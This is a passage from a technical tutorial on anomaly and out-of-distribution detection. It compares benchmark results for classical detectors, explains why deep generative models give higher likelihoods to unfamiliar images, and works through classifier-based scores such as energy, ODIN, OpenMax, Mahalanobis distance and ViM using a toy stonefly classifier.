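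Density estimation also becomes harder as the number of variables grows, because the examples become too sparse to show where the data are dense. Dietterich says that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as exp((*d* + 4)/2), where *d* is the number of variables. Going from two variables to 20 would multiply the amount needed by about 8,100.

Irrelevant variables also make anomalies harder to detect, because they add noise to *D*². In the two-variable example, the point (3, −2) has a *D*² of 14.81, and only about 0.06% of nominal inputs have one that large. If we add 98 independent variables that have nothing to do with the anomaly, each adds 1 to *D*² on average, for nominal and anomalous inputs alike. The anomaly's *D*² rises to about 113, but nominal inputs now average 100 with a standard deviation of 14, and about 18% of them exceed 113. A detector using all 100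 variables could therefore hardly distinguish the anomaly from nominal inputs.

A classifier can learn from its labels to ignore useless variables. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, point out that an anomaly detector has no labels, so its user can define the task only by choosing the variables.

### What Emmott and colleagues found

Emmott and colleagues, a group that includes Dietterich, tested eight detectors on benchmarks derived from 19 public data sets. Each data set had at least 1,000 examples and no more than 200 variables. They split its classes into nominal and anomalous groups, so that the anomalies came from a real and distinct process, and then varied four factors:

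- the share of anomalies, from 0.1% to 10%;
- how hard the individual points were to tell apart, as judged by a classifier trained with the labels;
- whether the anomalies were clustered or scattered;
- the number of irrelevant variables, which they made by resampling the values of real variables at random.

At the highest setting, they added about three irrelevant variables for every original one, enough to double the average distance between points.

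The paper describes 25,685 benchmarks. Dietterich's 2021 summary of the project covers 11,888 that he calls non-trivial. There, *k* nearest neighbours and isolation forest did best, and the two kernel boundary methods, OCSVM and SVDD, did worst. The paper didn't test a plain nearest-neighbour detector, but its results for isolation forest and the boundary methods match the summary's. The AUROCs below are converted from the paper's averages, which leave out the 41% of benchmarks on which no detector clearly beat chance.

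| Detector | Approach | All benchmarks | No irrelevant variables added | Most irrelevant variables added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | random splits | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian mixtures | density | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| LOF | distance | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Robust kernel density | density | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ABOD | angles between neighbours | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| LODA | density along random directions | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
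| OCSVM | boundary | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SVDD | boundary | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Isolation forest leads only because of the benchmarks with irrelevant variables. On the other benchmarks, robust kernel density estimation does best and isolation forest comes fourth. Emmott and colleagues therefore recommend isolation forest when there are many variables of unknown quality, and density estimates or ABOD when the user trusts the variables. They don't recommend OCSVM or SVDD because they could not find settings that made them competitive, but they don't conclude that the methods are bad.

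The choice of data affected the results more than the choice of detector. In a statistical model of the AUROC results, leaving out the identity of the source data set lowered the explained share of variation by 24 percentage points, while leaving out the detector lowered it by five. Emmott and colleagues could make either robust kernel density or LODA rank first by selecting four of the 19 sources, depending on the measure reported. They also tried a trivial detector that scores each input by its distance from the mean. Isolation forest's AUROC was only about 11% higher than this baseline on average, and both boundary methods did worse than the baseline.

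### Later comparisons

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 data sets. Fourteen of the algorithms used no labels, and none of these was statistically better than all the others. The differences were clearer when the researchers generated anomalies of a single type. LOF did best on local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with nearby points, and *k* nearest neighbours did best on global anomalies, which are scattered across the whole range of the data. OCSVM, one of the weakest methods in the earlier study, was the best label-free method on anomalies that formed a distant cluster.

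Nearly all the label-free methods performed worse when anomalies were repeated. When Han and colleagues included each anomaly six times, the median AUROC of these methods fell by about 16%. For a nearest-neighbour detector, for example, an anomaly with an identical copy in the training data has a neighbour at distance zero, so it can look normal.

The largest recent comparison casts doubt on both studies. In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) ran 14 methods on 2,446 data sets (1,646 real and 800 synthetic). They ranked the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector puts true anomalies nearer the top of its list. An ensemble of Gaussian mixtures came second, LOF tied for fifth and *k* nearest neighbours came seventh. OCSVM came tenth and isolation forest only twelfth.

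Isolation forest may have done worse partly because the tests differed. Ding and colleagues trained every method on nominal examples only, whereas Emmott and colleagues gave their detectors unlabelled mixtures that contained the anomalies. The new benchmarks also don't deliberately add irrelevant variables, the condition in which isolation forest had its advantage. And Ding and colleagues averaged each older method's results over a range of settings, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning, although they found isolation forest relatively insensitive to its settings.

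They also argue that ADBench favours nearest neighbours because most of its anomalies resemble Gaussian noise spread across all the variables. In 2024, DTE, a method based on the same idea as image-generating diffusion models, ranked first on ADBench, just ahead of *k* nearest neighbours. Ding and colleagues show that the best-performing version of DTE ranks inputs in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to their *k* nearest neighbours.

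OutFormer, a neural network trained in advance on many synthetic tables, ranked first in the new comparison. Given up to 1,000 nominal examples from a new data set, it scores other inputs without further training. Some of the researchers who built the benchmark also built OutFormer, so an independent test would be useful. OutFormer's lead over the Gaussian mixtures is small, with an average rank of 4.84 against 4.88, and the mixtures ranked higher on one of the two collections of real data. Neural networks trained separately on each data set mostly did worse than the older methods. *ICLAD* (2026) likewise reports that deep models don't consistently beat strong classical ones on tabular data.

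Labels made a larger difference than any of these choices. Han and colleagues found that most methods that can use a few labels beat the best label-free method when just 1% of the training anomalies were labelled. Ding and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier trained on labelled anomalies consistently beat OutFormer, though they had kept only data sets on which such a classifier worked reasonably well. A stream survey could collect labelled examples of leaves and stones, which turn up in many nets, but not of a species that nobody has yet caught.

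## Why do generative models sometimes find unfamiliar images more likely than familiar ones?

Gaussian and kernel density estimates work poorly on photographs, which have thousands of variables. A deep generative model is a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Many such models can also compute a density for an image, called its likelihood. Researchers hoped to use these models to check a classifier's inputs and withhold its answer whenever the likelihood was low. Bishop suggested using density models this way in 1994. But in 2018 several groups found that the models could assign higher likelihoods to completely different kinds of images than to images like those they were trained on.

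### How a normalizing flow computes a density

A normalizing flow is a generative model that gives an exact density. It learns an invertible function *f* that turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *z* of the same length, so that the lists from training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian. Running *f* backwards turns random Gaussian numbers into new images. The density of an image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

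log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The first term is the Gaussian density at *z*. The second, the volume term, measures how much *f* stretches or shrinks the space around *x*. For example, with one variable, *f*(*x*) = *x*/2 halves every distance, so the density at *x* is half the standard Gaussian density at *x*/2. The result is a bell curve twice as wide and half as tall.

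Training adjusts *f* to raise the likelihood of the training images. Because a density must integrate to one, raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere, so it seemed reasonable to expect lower likelihoods for unrelated images.

### Photographs and house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed likelihoods for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They also trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The results are in bits per dimension, the surprisal in bits divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

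| Training data | New images of the same kind | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, not just the likelihoods of a few odd images, so a detector that flags low likelihoods would do worse than guessing here.

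The same thing happened with two other generative models: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which represents images with a compressed code. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. A Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods, so the effect runs in only one direction. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

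Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term, which was higher for SVHN, caused the effect. But when they built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, SVHN still received higher likelihoods. They derived an approximate explanation for this version. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average image, but SVHN varies less around it. Summed over the pixels, the variances of its three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. If log-density falls away from a central peak, a dataset that stays closer to the peak has a higher average likelihood. This also explains why the effect is one-sided, and it correctly predicted that turning an image's colours towards grey raises its likelihood.

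### Density is not probability

An image can have a high likelihood under a model even if the model almost never generates images like it. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is densest at the origin, where its density is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a distance of √1000, or about 31.6. Yet about 95% of its samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin. The region near the origin has so little volume that it contains almost no probability, despite its high density.

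Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that something similar happens with images. An all-black picture had the highest density of any input they gave their clothing model, but the model never generated one. Nor did the CIFAR-10 model generate anything resembling a house number. They therefore propose checking whether an input belongs to the typical set, the region where surprisal is close to its average value and where nearly all samples fall. For a batch of *M* inputs the anomaly score is

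|(1/*M*) Σₘ −log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H*|,

where *H* is the average surprisal of the training images. A batch gets a high score if its likelihood is too low or too high. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a single point at the origin scores 500 and a point at distance 31.6 scores about zero.

The test detected the OOD images in several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of collections varied drastically between generative models. It cannot detect OOD images that have ordinary likelihoods. It also works better on batches than on single images, because averaging removes much of the variation between images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that in most applications inputs do not arrive in batches that are entirely nominal or entirely OOD.

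### Density depends on the choice of measurements

Even a perfect density estimate can rank the same objects differently after a change of units. Suppose the larvae of one species all have the same shape and differ only in length *x*, which runs from 0 to 1 with density 2*x*. One biologist records length, another the area of the larva in the photograph, which is proportional to *x*², and a third its volume, proportional to *x*³. If *z* = *f*(*x*) is the new measurement, its density is the old density divided by the slope of *f*:

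*p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) = *p*_X(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

For area this is 2*x*/2*x* = 1, and for volume it is 2*x*/3*x*² = 2/(3*x*).

| Measurement | Density for a larva of length 0.5 | Density for a larva of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 2 |
| Area | 1 | 1 |
| Volume | 1.33 | 0.67 |

If the biologist measures length, the small larvae are the anomalies, but if the biologist measures volume, the large ones are. If the biologist measures area, no larva is more anomalous than any other. Yet each measurement can be calculated exactly from either of the others.

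Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make this argument for any number of dimensions. They hold that, given unlimited data, whether an object is anomalous should not depend on how it is encoded. But under weak conditions, an invertible change of variables can make any distribution uniform, and another can give each point almost any chosen density. Typicality tests have the same problem, because under a uniform density every input has exactly the average surprisal and therefore passes.

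The argument shows that low density is evidence of an anomaly only if the encoding is already suited to detecting anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that users have to state such assumptions explicitly. The argument does not explain why house numbers in particular get such high likelihoods, since that depends on the pixel representation and the actual models.

### What the models learn from pixels

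The design of flows suggests a more specific explanation. Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses a small network to predict the others from them. It then subtracts the prediction and stretches the remainder. When the prediction is accurate, the remainder is small, so the layer can stretch it a lot without pushing *z* into a region where the Gaussian density is low. This makes the volume term large, and therefore the likelihood too.

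Kirichenko and colleagues examined a normalizing flow trained on images of clothing. When a layer's known and hidden pixels alternate in a chessboard pattern, the network can predict each hidden pixel from its neighbours, because adjacent pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any picture. The network did this just as well for handwritten digits, which it had never seen. Large areas of one colour make prediction especially easy, which would explain the high likelihoods of digits, house numbers and flat-coloured images.

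They tested this by narrowing the prediction networks so that the networks could not simply copy local detail. On Fashion-MNIST, the clothing then got higher likelihoods than the digits. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the gap shrank, but house numbers still got slightly higher likelihoods. Replacing the pixels with 1,792 features from a network trained to classify photographs helped more. Flows trained on the features of CelebA or SVHN images separated each from the other collections almost perfectly. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached an AUROC of only 0.73 against SVHN, though this was still far better than with pixels.

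The flows did not lack capacity, since Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained them to give high likelihoods to one collection of images and low likelihoods to another. Ordinary training includes no collection that must receive low likelihoods, and models that achieve the same likelihood on their training images can have very different densities everywhere else. The design of the network determines which of these densities it learns. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) supports this explanation, having found the problem less severe in flows that use neither convolutions, which process small patches of an image, nor coupling layers.

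Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, conclude that the models' density estimates are wrong. They argue that the process behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a picture of a house number, so the true density of house numbers is zero and a model that gives them a high density has made an estimation error. They reject the typical-set explanation because it treats house numbers as possible but extremely rare members of CIFAR-10.

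This objection applies to the typical set of the data. Nalisnick and colleagues' test uses the typical set of the model, and a model can give house numbers too high a density yet almost never generate them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typicality tests may work by correcting for estimation error. Their view also limits Le Lan and Dinh's argument from coordinates, which assumes a density above zero everywhere, because a density of zero stays zero under any invertible change of coordinates. In practice this helps little, since a model cannot learn exactly where the density should be zero from a finite set of photographs. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental cause as unresolved.

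### The other half of the ratio

The chance that an input is foreign depends on the ratio of OOD to nominal density, *p*ₐ(*x*)/*p*⁺(*x*). A generative model of the nominal data estimates only the denominator, so even a correct estimate is not enough to determine that chance. Unlike the density alone, the ratio does not depend on the choice of measurements, because a change of variables divides both densities by the same amount.

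*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with one variable. Nominal values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The model is a bell curve with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ, and the detector flags values that have low density under the model.

The model fits the nominal data exactly when μ = 0, and it then gives −3 and 3 the same anomaly score. But the ratio of the anomaly density to the nominal density is e^(2*x* − 2), which is about 55 at 3 and about 0.0003 at −3, so a value of −3 is almost certainly nominal. A better detector would flag only large values. Moving μ far to the left produces such a detector, because the model's density then falls steadily as *x* increases, even though the model now fits the nominal data very badly.

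| Model mean μ | Fit to nominal data | AUROC, OOD mean at 2 | AUROC, OOD mean at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| far to the left | very poor | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last column adds a case that Li and colleagues do not discuss, in which the OOD values are on the other side. Here the badly fitting model fails almost completely, while the accurate model does as well as before. The badly fitting model does better in the original case only because someone knew where the OOD values would be. The example therefore shows that a better fit need not mean better detection, but it does not show that a poor model is a sensible choice.

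Li and colleagues found the same mismatch in real data. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to features of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then made the fit worse by replacing the mixture's covariances step by step with a trivial one. The model got better at detecting images from other categories at every step. Among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with the best likelihoods were not reliably the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

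Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood alone is the best possible score if OOD inputs are spread uniformly. But images spread uniformly over all possible pixel values are random static, which most users aren't trying to detect.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any score that reduces an input to one number, there is an OOD process on which it does no better than guessing. For example, the density of an isotropic two-dimensional Gaussian depends only on distance from the centre. If an OOD process produced points with the same distribution of distances but all in one direction, a density score could not distinguish them from the Gaussian's own samples.

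### Repairs

Several methods supply a substitute for the missing numerator of the likelihood ratio. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that an image's background, such as the black area around a digit, distorts its likelihood. It proposes training a second model on randomly altered copies of the training images. Salehi and colleagues explain that the alterations should damage the subject more than the background, so that both models learn the background equally well. The anomaly score is log *p*₀(*x*) − log *p*(*x*), where *p*₀ is the second model and *p* is the original, so the background's contribution cancels.

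*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) subtracts an image's losslessly compressed size from its surprisal, so a simple image no longer looks familiar just because it is simple. This method doesn't require training a second model.

A third method, likelihood regret, briefly retrains the model on the test image and measures how much the likelihood rises. The model should have little left to learn from a nominal image, so the rise should be small. The extra training makes each decision slower.

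*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares these methods on a VAE trained on clothing. The figures are AUROCs.

| OOD images | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| KMNIST Japanese characters | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 | 0.992 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
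| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 0.995 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.999 |

The complexity correction solves the problem with digits but reduces noise detection from perfect to chance. Noise is improbable under the model but also hard to compress, so subtracting the complexity removes the evidence. The likelihood ratio has a similar trade-off with house numbers. Likelihood regret does well throughout, though these results come from one model and one easy set of nominal images.

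More recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that even their exact likelihoods have the same limitations as those of earlier models. A common alternative is to add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. This can fail for the same reason that flows do. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often accurately restored noisy close-ups of textures, which were not in its training data. Its training loss, used as a score, failed badly on these pictures but worked reasonably well on nature photographs from another collection.

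Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, also report that diffusion models can reconstruct OOD inputs as well as nominal ones, or better. They add a second signal, the sensitivity of the network's internal features while it removes noise, and report an average AUROC about six percentage points above the strongest earlier methods they tested. *EigenScore* (2025) measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one. Barkley (2025), in *SCOPED*, combines the slope and curvature of the model's log-density into one number, then uses a kernel density estimate to find which values are rare among nominal images. An image can therefore be flagged because its value is too high or too low, as in a typicality test. Barkley reports that the method is much faster than earlier diffusion-based detectors and more accurate than most, but slightly less accurate than the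 best.

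## How can a trained classifier's own outputs and features serve as an alarm?

A trained classifier computes features and logits for every photograph. A detector can turn these numbers into an anomaly score without retraining the classifier. Some scores use only the logits, some use the features, and some use both. Each type misses different unfamiliar inputs.

The example throughout is an invented classifier for three species of stonefly. It gives a larva of one of these species the logits (10, 7, 7) and a leaf the logits (4, 1, 1). The larva's softmax confidence is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 2e⁷) = 0.909. The leaf's is the same, because each of its logits is 6 lower and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax.

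### Confidence, entropy, maximum logit and energy

The oldest of these scores is the negative of the softmax confidence, −maxₖ *p*ₖ. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it because classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on inputs they classify correctly. They measured an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against photographs of scenes, 0.85 for one trained on handwritten digits and tested against letters in printed typefaces, and only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspapers and tested on blogs.

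A classifier's confidence is useful for ranking inputs even when its value is misleading. The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but most real digits got an even higher confidence, so the AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 0.90.

Entropy, −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which ranks inputs in the same order as entropy. Its results were highly correlated with those of the softmax confidence. Both scores work only if an unfamiliar input makes the classifier undecided. Neither can distinguish the leaf from the larva, because their probabilities are identical.

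The maximum logit score, −maxₖ ℓₖ, is −10 for the larva and −4 for the leaf, so it separates them. It assumes that an unfamiliar input provides only weak evidence for any class. It also differs from confidence when many classes look alike. If five similar species each get a logit of 10 and all the others get far less, the confidence is only 20%, but the largest logit is still 10. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) that the two scores often perform similarly on CIFAR-10, but the maximum logit can do substantially better on ImageNet, which has many more classes.

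Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

The energy is −10.09 for the larva and −4.09 for the leaf, and higher energy means a more anomalous input. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

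The identity log maxₖ *p*ₖ = maxₖ ℓₖ + *E*(*x*) links the three scores. Both sides equal 10 − 10.09 = −0.09 for the larva and 4 − 4.09 = −0.09 for the leaf. On familiar inputs the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so adding them cancels much of the information in each.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the density of the data. If we define a density *p*(*x*) = exp(−*E*(*x*))/*Z*, where the constant *Z* makes it integrate to one, then −log *p*(*x*) equals the energy plus log *Z*. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likewise uses energy in place of −log *p*(*x*), since adding a constant does not change how inputs are ranked.

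However, this formula defines a density for any logits, even those of an untrained network. Liu and colleagues point out that each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, which tends to lower the energy of the training examples. But ordinary training has no step that raises the energy of all other inputs. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits lowers its energy by that number without changing the training loss, so a classifier could in principle fit its training labels equally well with energies unrelated to the density of the data.

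Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD image datasets. Replacing softmax confidence with energy cut average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On texture images, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

Energy can also miss inputs that softmax confidence would catch. An input with logits (9, 9, 9) has a confidence of only one third, but its energy is −10.10, slightly lower than the larva's, so the energy score ranks it as more familiar.

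### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, modify softmax confidence in two ways. Their method, ODIN, first divides every logit by a temperature *T*, often as high as 1,000:

*S*(*x*; *T*) = maxₖ exp(ℓₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/*T*)

With *K* classes and a high temperature, this is approximately

1 / [*K* − (1/*T*) Σⱼ (ℓₘₐₓ − ℓⱼ)],

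so the ranking depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the others.

A high temperature helps when a familiar input resembles two known classes. Suppose a larva of a known species looks much like another known species and gets the logits (10, 9, 1). At *T* = 1 its confidence is 0.731, below the leaf's 0.909. At *T* = 1,000 its confidence is 0.33444, slightly above the leaf's 0.33400. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in a photograph of a dog, where the logit for "cat" was close to the one for "dog" but those for vehicles were much lower. An OOD image had one large logit and a group of similar smaller ones. Temperature does not separate the leaf from the first larva, because the gaps between their logits are the same.

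ODIN's second change is to the image. It moves every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the confidence:

*x̃* = *x* + ε sign(∇ₓ log *S*(*x*; *T*))

The log of the confidence rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. If ε is 0.001 and the absolute slopes add up to 40 for the larva and 10 for the leaf, the increases are 0.04 and 0.01, so the two pictures no longer have the same confidence. Liang and colleagues found that slopes tend to be steeper on nominal images. The anomaly score is −*S*(*x̃*; *T*).

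On a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against small crops of ImageNet photographs, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues chose *T* and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD collection and tested on the rest. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives a different ε for each collection. Someone guarding against unknown inputs has no such images for tuning, although Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little.

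ODIN assumes that an unfamiliar input has shallow slopes and a small gap between its logits. A leaf with logits (4, −2, −2) violates the assumption about the gap, because its average gap of 6 is twice the first larva's. ODIN also struggles with unseen classes from the same image collection. When Liang and colleagues trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested on the other 20, ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

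### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) uses the pattern of all the logits to detect unknown inputs. A picture of a hammerhead shark normally also raises the logits for other sharks and large fish. An image constructed to get a high hammerhead score often lacks this pattern. The paper's method, OpenMax, measures how far an input's logits are from the usual pattern for a class and moves part of their value to an extra class for unknown inputs.

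1. For each class *k*, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. This gives the mean vector *m*ₖ.
2. Measure the distance from *m*ₖ to each of those logit vectors, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests this distribution. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest distances. The fit gives a function *F*ₖ(*d*) that rises from 0 to 1 with distance and serves as the probability that the input is an outlier for class *k*.
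3. For a new image, rank the classes by logit. For the class at rank *i* among the top *a*, calculate the weight ωₖ = 1 − [(*a* − *i*)/*a*] *F*ₖ(*d*ₖ). Bendale and Boult used *a* = 10. All other classes keep a weight of 1.
4. Multiply each logit by its weight, and add up the amounts removed to get a logit for the unknown class: ℓ₀ = Σₖ ℓₖ(1 − ωₖ).
5. Apply softmax to all *K* + 1 logits. Reject the image if the unknown class wins or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

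The third step of the printed algorithm uses 1 − *F* instead of *F*, which would penalise the closest matches most. The version here follows the description in the text.

Let *a* = 3, and suppose the mean vector of the first class is (10, 7, 7). The leaf is 10.4 away from that mean and about as far from the others, so let *F* be 1 for all three classes. The weights are then 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The logits become 1.33, 0.67 and 1, and the unknown class gets a logit of 3, the total removed from the other classes. Softmax then gives the unknown class a probability of 70%. The larva lies exactly at its class mean, so its stonefly logit isn't reduced and it is still classified as a stonefly.

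Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet. They used 50,000 images from known categories, 15,000 from categories missing from the training set, and 15,000 unrecognisable images made to fool a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax confidence with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network with no rejection. It was likely to miss unknown categories that differed only slightly from known ones.

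It can also miss an input with very low logits, because it moves a fraction of each logit, and a fraction of a logit near zero is small. An input with logits (0, −3, −3) is even farther from the first class mean than the leaf. With the same weights, its unknown class gets a logit of −1 and a probability of only 24%, so the first stonefly has the highest probability, at 64%. Bendale and Boult therefore keep the confidence threshold in the last step as a second check.

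### What the logits leave out

Logits contain only part of the information in the features. A network with 1,024 features and 54 classes has at least 970 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers altered images while changing the features only in these directions. The resulting pictures looked nothing like the training images, but the classifier remained highly confident.

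The stonefly classifier can show this if it has four features. Let the first three equal the three logits, and the fourth have zero weight for every class. The class means are (10, 7, 7, 0), (7, 10, 7, 0) and (7, 7, 10, 0). Every feature has a variance of 4 within each class, and the fourth is always 2 or −2 in training. The larva's features are (10, 7, 7, 2) and the leaf's are (4, 1, 1, 2).

Suppose a small stone has features (10, 7, 7, 10). Its fourth feature is five times as large as any in training, but its logits are identical to the larva's. Softmax confidence, entropy, maximum logit, energy and OpenMax therefore cannot distinguish it from the larva. The bound on open space risk proved for OpenMax does not help, because it applies to distances between logit vectors.

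### Distances between features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean. They use the features of the training images to compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all the classes together. For the toy classifier, the score is the squared straight-line distance divided by 4. The larva scores 1, the stone 25 and the leaf 28, so the score detects both the stone and the leaf as out-of-distribution.

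Lee and colleagues justify the score with a known result. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class, then the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, because many other feature distributions also give softmax probabilities. As evidence that the Gaussian assumption is reasonable, they found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the original network.

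Their published results also depend on two additions, an ODIN-style change to the image and a weighted sum of scores from several layers. They measured the effect of each using a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the OOD images.

| Method | House numbers caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis with image change | 92.3% |
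| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% |

Without the additions, the Mahalanobis score was clearly worse than ODIN. According to *Igeood* (2022), a logistic regression sets the layer weights using a validation set that contains OOD examples. Lee and colleagues report that the method also performs well when tuned without OOD examples.

The Gaussian assumption fails if a class forms two separate groups. Suppose one feature is near −5 for larvae photographed from above and near 5 for the same species photographed from below. The class mean is then 0, although no larvae have values near 0, and an unfamiliar object with a value of 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score.

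Nearest-neighbour detection on the features avoids this problem. The object at 0 is about 5 away from its nearest neighbours, so it stands out. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that this approach makes no explicit assumption about how the features are arranged, but requires a slow search for every input. The approach still assumes that nominal inputs have enough close neighbours. Some classes in the Finnish lake collection have only one training specimen. If the score uses the tenth neighbour, then for another specimen from such a class, that neighbour must belong to a different class, which can cause a false alarm.

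Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe the Mahalanobis score as good on small images such as those in CIFAR-10 but unstable on ImageNet in early tests. Later work largely fixed the instability by rescaling every feature vector to the same length. Rescaling discards the original length, which can be the only sign that an input is unusual.

### ViM

Energy can catch the leaf and the fourth feature can reveal the stone. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two kinds of evidence.

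1. Shift the features so that the logits no longer contain a constant term. The toy classifier has none.
2. Find the *D* directions that account for most of the training features, as in PCA. *In or Out?* (2023) follows the original recommendation of 1,000 directions for networks with at least 2,048 features.
3. Compute the residual *r*(*x*), the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside those directions.
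4. Multiply it by a constant *c* to get a virtual logit ℓ₀ = *c r*(*x*). The constant is the average largest logit in training divided by the average residual.
5. Add ℓ₀ to the other logits and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the anomaly score.

This ranks inputs in the same order as the simpler formula

*c r*(*x*) − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ),

which is the scaled residual plus the energy.

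In the toy classifier, the three main directions are the first three features, so the residual is the size of the fourth. The average largest logit is about 10 and the average residual is 2, so *c* is about 5. The table adds a patch of glare with features five times as large as the larva's. Low values are suspicious in the confidence column, and high values are suspicious in the last three columns.

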